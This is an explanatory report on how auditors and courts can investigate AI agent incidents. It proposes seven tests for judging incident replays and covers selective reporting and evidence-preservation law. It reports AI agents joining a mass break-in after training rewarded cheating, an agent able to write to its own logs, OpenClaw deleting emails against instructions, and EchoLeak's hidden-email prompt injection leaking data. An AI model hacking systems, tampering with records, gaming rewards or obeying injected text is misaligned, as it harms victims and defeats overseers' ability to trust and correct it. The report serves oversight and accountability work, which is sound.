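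To find out what caused OpenAI's incident, someone would have to retrain OpenAI's model without the rewards for cheating and compare the retrained model with the original under the same conditions. Only OpenAI could do this or allow someone else to do it.

The eight zeros are also less reassuring than they look. The variant's error range is consistent with about 50 runs. If the other models also had 50 runs each, each zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 6 percent. OpenAI's rate may have been lower, since it launched tens of thousands of agents and 700 attackers out of 20,000 would be 3.5 percent. But among the agents already on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. The zeros are therefore much stronger evidence if Anthropic's models usually found and read the board than if they rarely did.

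### How independent the investigation was

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, praises the researchers but accuses OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wants neutral investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the NTSB gets, by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR itself wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved and study the training data. METR's staff could not run the model that led the attack or study its training data.

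The report contains other support for this criticism. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response. They admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it. That statement is useful, but it applies only to the evidence they saw.

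The researchers argue that early access was worth having even on these terms, and they consider it a strong precedent. No law or court order appears to have required OpenAI to let them in. They started eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role, while it was still investigating and its staff could answer questions about how they had collected the data. When the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied more transcripts and raised the limits on how fast the researchers could analyse them.

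thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that OpenAI's report mostly left the main questions unanswered and that METR and Redwood's outside report revealed far more. Without the outside report, the public would have had only OpenAI's assurance that tampering had not reached the logs that mattered.

The critics are still right that the quality of the investigation depended on OpenAI's goodwill. On 3 August, the researchers proposed collecting a much broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing transcripts because collecting the rest would take too long. It changed its mind after their second visit, when the comparison with the message board had shown how much data was missing. If it had refused, the researchers would have had to publish an account based on about 30 percent of the activity.

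## What the cases share, and tests for auditors and courts

Like the researchers who visited OpenAI, other outsiders lacked something important. In the table, "not reported" means the published accounts do not settle the point.

| Case | Claim | Who held the record | Who chose the inputs | Validated for that use? | All runs disclosed? | Did an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Perma* | The anti-skid device would have worked | Perma's expert | Perma's experts | No | No | No |
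| Horizon prosecutions | The missing money was a real loss | Fujitsu | The Post Office chose which data to request | No | No simulation, but Fujitsu's engineer left out known bugs | No, but the claimants' expert examined error reports years later |
| Flight 1549 | Only an immediate turn could have reached a runway | The NTSB | A group led by the NTSB | Not reported | Yes, including the number discarded | Outsiders took part, but nobody used another simulator |
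| Uber, Tempe | Newer software would have braked in time | Uber and the NTSB | Uber | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Waymo, Santa Monica | An attentive human would have hit the girl at 14 mph | Waymo and the NTSB | Waymo | Only for other kinds of conflict | No | Not reported |
| Cruise | Updated software would have stayed where it stopped | Cruise | Cruise | Not reported | No | Not reported |
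| Tesla, Key Largo | No car would have avoided the crash | Tesla, and the car's own computer | Each side made its own assumptions | Not reported | Not reported | The plaintiffs' expert recovered the missing data |
| Grok | Three instructions caused the posts | xAI | xAI | Not reported | No | No |
| Anthropic | Biased reasoning and recklessness led to the break-ins | Anthropic | Anthropic | Partly | Many runs, but perhaps not all | METR had published nothing by early December |
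| OpenAI | A new monitor would have raised the alarm a day early | OpenAI | OpenAI | Not reported | No | No |

The party that made the claim usually also chose the simulation's inputs. Flight 1549 is the clearest exception, and the only case in which the published account gives the number of runs that investigators discarded.

In the Horizon, Cruise and Tesla cases, the first account was overturned because somebody obtained more of the record, not because of better simulations. Anthropic's is the only case here in which new runs overturned an explanation while the transcripts stayed the same. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the record. These cases are a biased sample, though, because we learn that a record was withheld only if somebody finds it.

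### Seven tests in order

In the next table, a fatal failure means the simulation should have no weight as evidence about the claim. The claim may still be true, and other evidence may prove it.

| Test | Fatal if | Only reduces weight if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the record intact? | The gap covers the disputed moment or the input to the replay, and no other record fills it. | The gap is elsewhere, or an outside log covers it. |
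| 2. Did the same version of the system run? | The claim is about why the original failed, or how often, and nobody has shown that the versions behave alike. | Tests show that the two versions behave alike on the disputed point. |
| 3. Do the conditions match? | A known difference could have produced the result by itself. | The result held when the developer varied the doubtful conditions. |
| 4. Has anyone validated the simulation for this claim? | The claim is an absolute figure, such as a speed or a failure rate, and nobody has compared such figures with real ones. | The claim is only that one condition gives a higher rate than another. |
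| 5. Does the result survive changes to disputed inputs? | The answer reverses within the range that competent experts accept. | The size of the effect changes but its direction does not. |
| 6. Has the developer reported all the runs? | It will not say how many it made or how it chose the ones it reports. | It gives every result but has lost some of the details. |
| 7. Has someone else repeated the work? | The developer refused a supervised repeat without a good reason. | Nobody has had the time or money yet. |

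Applying the tests in this order saves effort, because repeating a replay that starts from the wrong input doesn't correct the input. A simulation that passes the first six tests is useful evidence even if nobody has repeated it yet.

These verdicts are proposals, and no court has adopted them as a set. An American judge would apply Rule 702 and could decide that a failure in the right-hand column also justifies exclusion.

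#### The record and the agent's access to it

AI Investigations advises investigators to establish whether the agent could write to its own record. In the Hugging Face attack, it could. Most of the transcripts still showed no clear falsification, and their account of the main events agreed with outside records, so the section heading "The transcript is not evidence" in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* goes too far. But an auditor should give little weight to any important entry that no independent log confirms.

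A transcript can also be accurate but incomplete. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted large numbers of emails from the inbox of an alignment director at Meta, who had told it not to take action. The usual explanation is context compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a long session with a summary. If the summary dropped the instruction, a saved copy of every message would still show the agent receiving it. According to AI Investigations, this explanation is the director's reconstruction, and nobody else has examined it. To test it, an investigator would need the summary the model received.

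#### Validation when nobody knows the right answer

A claim about why a model acted can't be checked against a measurement, as an engineer can check a simulated speed against a measured one. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to tell whether a model's behaviour comes from malign intent, acknowledges this and relies on agreement between independent experiments. The researchers used six practice settings in which models behave in worrying ways. They read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then changed the environment to test them.

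Agreement between experiments is good evidence only if they could have failed separately. Five tests on the retailer's rebuilt database would all inherit any mistake in the backup. An auditor should ask for at least one test that uses different data or that somebody else designed.

#### Disputed inputs

Prompt wording is one of the inputs that need varying. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a blackmail test in which removing one instruction made a large difference. This suggests that whoever writes the prompt for a sandbox reconstruction has a lot of control over the result. If the original prompt is lost, the developer should report results for several plausible versions, and the other side should write some of those versions.

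The retailer's developer could pass the first two tests if the database server's log matched the transcript and a fingerprint confirmed the model's weights. The previous night's backup leaves the third in doubt. If the label still affected the deletion rate with several different backups, the runs would support the comparative claim that a wrong label makes this deletion more likely. They would not show that the rate in real use is 6 percent, because nobody has compared the replay's rates with those of live sessions.

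### What selection does to a favourable result

Suppose a court thinks it equally likely that the developer was and was not at fault. The developer specifies one simulation in advance. Such a simulation favours the developer 80 percent of the time if it was not at fault, and 20 percent of the time if it was. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a favourable result:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | not at fault) / P(result | at fault)

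The odds start at 1 to 1, and the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds become 4 to 1, so the probability that the developer was not at fault rises to 80 percent.

Now suppose the developer can try ten independent settings and report the best, so it needs only one favourable result. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.2¹⁰, or almost exactly 100 percent, if the developer was not at fault, and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent, if it was. The ratio is now only 1.12, so a favourable report raises the probability that the developer was not at fault from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

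| Settings tried, with only the best reported | Chance of a favourable report if at fault | Probability of no fault after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

The reported run can be perfectly genuine in every row.

Full disclosure restores the value of the evidence. A developer could publish the same single favourable run whether or not it was at fault, but its full results would usually differ. If seven of the ten independent settings favour the developer, the ratio is 4⁷ / 4³ = 256, and the probability that it was not at fault exceeds 99 percent. A developer that was at fault would typically get about two favourable results in ten, and two would put the odds at 4,096 to 1 against it.

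Secrecy also hurts honest developers. If an auditor cannot tell whether a developer tried one setting or ten, and considers these equally likely, a favourable result brings the probability to only 62 percent. A developer that made only one run loses most of the benefit of a favourable result because it cannot prove that it stopped there.

Two of the assumptions are generous. Real settings are rarely independent, because they share a model, a transcript and often a rebuilt database. If all ten always produced the same result, the developer would gain nothing by choosing the best, but ten favourable results would also be no stronger evidence than one. Nobody has measured the 80 and 20 percent figures for replays of AI incidents. If the true figures were 60 and 40, even a single run specified in advance would raise the probability only to 60 percent.

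### Pre-registration after an unexpected event

Pre-registration means filing a plan with someone else before running the experiment. For a replay, the plan would specify the question, the restart point, the settings, the number of runs and the result that would count against the developer. This prevents the developer from changing the question after seeing the results.

Registering a plan in advance is harder after an incident than in a planned study, because the developer already knows how the original session ended and usually has to explore before it knows what to test. The developer can also make fifty private runs before registering a plan. The registration would then be nearly worthless, even though it accurately described the later runs.

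Several measures would help:

- The developer can adopt a standing protocol before any incident, with default restart points, numbers of runs and variations. Waymo's use of a fixed human benchmark has this advantage, although Waymo still chose when to publish a result.
- Software can log every run from the moment the developer learns of the incident, and deposit the log with an outsider each day. Exploration can then remain free, because the other side will be able to count it.
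- Where there are many transcripts, investigators can explore in one half and confirm what they find in the other. OpenAI's 1,300 transcripts would allow this, if investigators kept agents that had copied each other in the same half. The retailer has one session and nothing to split.
- The other side can choose some of the settings after the developer has committed itself to a method.

None of these tests can detect runs made on a machine outside the logging system. English courts order disclosure of preparatory runs partly for that reason, and a signed statement from the engineer who made the runs is still useful.

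A plan can also commit the developer to the wrong question, for instance by leaving out the confirmation prompt in the retailer's case. An auditor should compare the plan with the claim it is meant to support before the runs begin.

### Results against the developer's interest

A developer that publishes an unfavourable result has usually passed up a chance to publish a better one. With the earlier numbers, one unfavourable result from a run specified in advance makes the probability of fault 80 percent. But if a developer could report the best of ten independent settings and still reported an unfavourable one, all ten must have been unfavourable, and the odds of fault would be 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one.

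Real developers do not follow so simple a rule, so the figure of a million should not be applied to them, but the direction is right. The unflattering findings about Claude in Anthropic's September assessment, which noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* covers, deserve more trust than the milder findings in the July post.

The extra weight depends on the result really being costly, and there are several ways in which it may not be:

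- It may admit a small fault in place of a large one. Anthropic's July explanation blamed a badly configured test, and xAI's blamed instructions that it could delete in a minute.
- The facts may be coming out anyway. Cruise told NHTSA about the dragging in its third report, by which time others had exposed it.
- The blame may fall on someone else, such as a supplier or a retired model that the developer wants customers to replace.
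- Bad behaviour can advertise ability. A company whose model broke into a well-defended network has also told customers how capable the model is.

An admission can also be sincere but mistaken. An engineer who feels responsible may blame the last thing they changed, so the simulation runs still have to pass the same tests.

In American courts, the retailer can usually offer the developer's unfavourable report as evidence, because the hearsay rule does not cover a party's statements when the opponent uses them. The developer cannot rely on this rule to offer its own favourable report. It generally needs a witness, whom the retailer can cross-examine.

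### How the auditor's task differs from the court's

In a civil court, the retailer normally has to prove that its claim is more likely true than not. Suppose its other evidence makes the developer's fault 60 percent likely. One favourable run specified in advance would cut that to 27 percent, and the developer would win. The most favourable of ten runs would cut it only to 57 percent, and the retailer would still win. So a judge who doesn't know how many settings the developer tried could decide the case wrongly even if the runs themselves contain no errors.

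An auditor should set the acceptable chance of error for each program according to the harm an error could do. A 5 percent chance that a repair has failed may be tolerable for a program that sorts photographs, but it is far too high for one that can delete hospital records. Because approval depends on this risk, an auditor can refuse it without deciding who was to blame.

Auditors can also act sooner than courts, examining a language model within weeks of a failure, while engineers still remember what they changed. The Key Largo verdict came six years after the crash, and after a similar delay the model may be long out of service. A court usually holds only one trial, so its experts depend on what somebody preserved at the start.

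Courts can compel AI developers to produce evidence, but most outside auditors have only the access that a contract gives them. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation from Congress to testify at a hearing on 30 September.

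The remedy sought determines which simulation is useful. To award damages, a court asks what caused the loss. To grant an injunction, which orders a party to do or stop doing something, it also has to consider what is likely to happen next. Liu describes a suit for an injunction that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed against OpenAI in California on 29 September. The group is not asking for money. It wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. If the case reaches the evidence stage, estimates of how often current agents break out would matter to the judge almost as much as to an auditor.

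Courts and auditors also treat repairs differently. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, the retailer generally cannot use the developer's later update to prove that the earlier version was defective, because allowing this could discourage repairs. An auditor should examine the update closely, since it shows what the developer thought had gone wrong.

### Duties to keep the evidence

Evidence can disappear before anyone thinks of a lawsuit. The AI Investigations playbook for the first four hours after an agent does harm warns that stopping the agent destroys evidence. It recommends the least destructive step that will contain the harm, in this order: revoke the agent's credentials, disconnect it, suspend it, and only then kill the process. It also advises against immediately asking the agent why it acted, since every question adds to the context that investigators will later want to restore.

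#### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. AI Investigations lists the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 after a death, and 2 for widespread incidents or those affecting critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

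The article requires the provider to inform the authorities, but not to wait for their permission. It does not specify how to investigate, or expressly require the provider to keep a working copy of the old version. With software, keeping such a copy would remove most of the conflict between making repairs and preserving evidence, because the developer can save the faulty system and fix the live one on the same day.

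AI Investigations, which last reviewed its list in June 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 73 applies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, so a party needs to confirm the date for its own kind of system. Article 73 would probably not help the retailer anyway, because tidying a shop's database is not among the Act's high-risk uses.

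A separate EU code of practice covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, if they sign it. AI Investigations lists it as in effect since August 2025. It calls for an account of the chain of events and an analysis of root causes after a serious incident. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not yet described how to conduct such an analysis or what information to use.

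#### The EU Product Liability Directive

Member states must put the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

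This is nearly the reverse of the English presumption that computers work properly. It will probably also lead developers to bring more simulations to court, since a replay is an obvious way to rebut a presumed defect.

The directive does not cover the retailer either, because it compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. If an agent deleted a customer's family photographs, the customer might have a claim, but a retailer that lost its orders would have to rely on its contract or ordinary national law.

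#### Rule 37(e) in American federal courts

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its present form since December 2015, covers lost electronic information. It applies when information that a party should have preserved for a current or expected lawsuit is lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced.

If one party's loss of information harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. More severe measures require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. With that finding, the judge may presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

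A developer can routinely delete records before its duty to preserve them begins. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. The retailer should therefore write to the developer within days, name the session, and ask it to keep the full input, the model version and the surrounding software. The letter makes it hard for the developer to argue later that it did not expect a claim.

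Neither Rule 37(e) nor the directive's disclosure order deals well with information that nobody recorded, because a party cannot lose or disclose a log it never made.

### Proposals for investigations

Ezell and colleagues propose to fill that gap with two levels of information. An incident report would contain a redacted log, the exact version of the model and system, non-sensitive settings such as the temperature, and the tools the agent used. The developer would keep more detailed records, including complete logs for each component and a change log for every new version, and give them to investigators on request. It would keep records longer where an incident is more likely or could do more harm, such as when agents help with financial decisions or can use a customer's accounts.

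EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe the attack but do not show whether the model mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as foreign and obeyed anyway. The two failures could need different fixes. To tell them apart, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Copilot's defences.

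METR published its own proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, on 28 July 2026. Under the proposal, developers would log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with outsiders leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, the questions to investigate include which safeguards were active, whether the agent deceived people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

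To answer them, outsiders would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- see complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interview staff
- search the training data with automated classifiers for similar incidents.

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests retraining the model without selected parts of its training data. This ablates the training instead of the prompt, so it would bear directly on the disagreement over whether Grok's instructions or its training produced the posts.

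METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower first reports so that the public gets basic facts sooner. Not every incident can get a full investigation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 alone documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

The proposal by Ezell and colleagues is more useful before an incident, because a developer can use it to decide what to save. METR's proposal, which is more useful afterwards, depends on the developer having saved that material.

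### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have good reason to object to this much access, because transcripts and training data can reveal methods that competitors might copy. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's autumn assessment of its research for this reason, and METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An incident investigation should include such a table so that readers can see which conclusions rest on evidence hidden from them. That will satisfy many auditors, but the retailer cannot challenge redacted evidence in court, so a court should also let the opposing expert see the material in confidence.

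Security is a better objection. A transcript of a break-in may contain working attacks and stolen passwords, and a faithful replay may require a model without its usual safeguards. Attackers also target outside investigators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks are a reason for investigators to work on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection, as Ezell and colleagues suggest, but they do not justify letting the developer choose the runs.

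Storing session logs costs little. A million sessions a day, at 50,000 characters each, come to about 50 gigabytes of plain text, which fits on a cheap memory card. Snapshots of files and databases take much more space, so a developer might reasonably keep them only for agents that can delete or publish things. Searching the logs is also feasible, since The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a search on that scale. Privacy is a more serious problem, because the logs contain customers' letters, medical questions and business secrets.

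Expert time costs more than storage. The developer could pay for the supervised repeat, since it chose to rely on the simulation, and the retailer could pay for its own expert to attend.

Ezell and colleagues add that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents at all. A developer may decide that it is safer to log less. The first of the seven tests gives developers a reason to record more, because a developer without an intact record cannot use a replay in its own defence.
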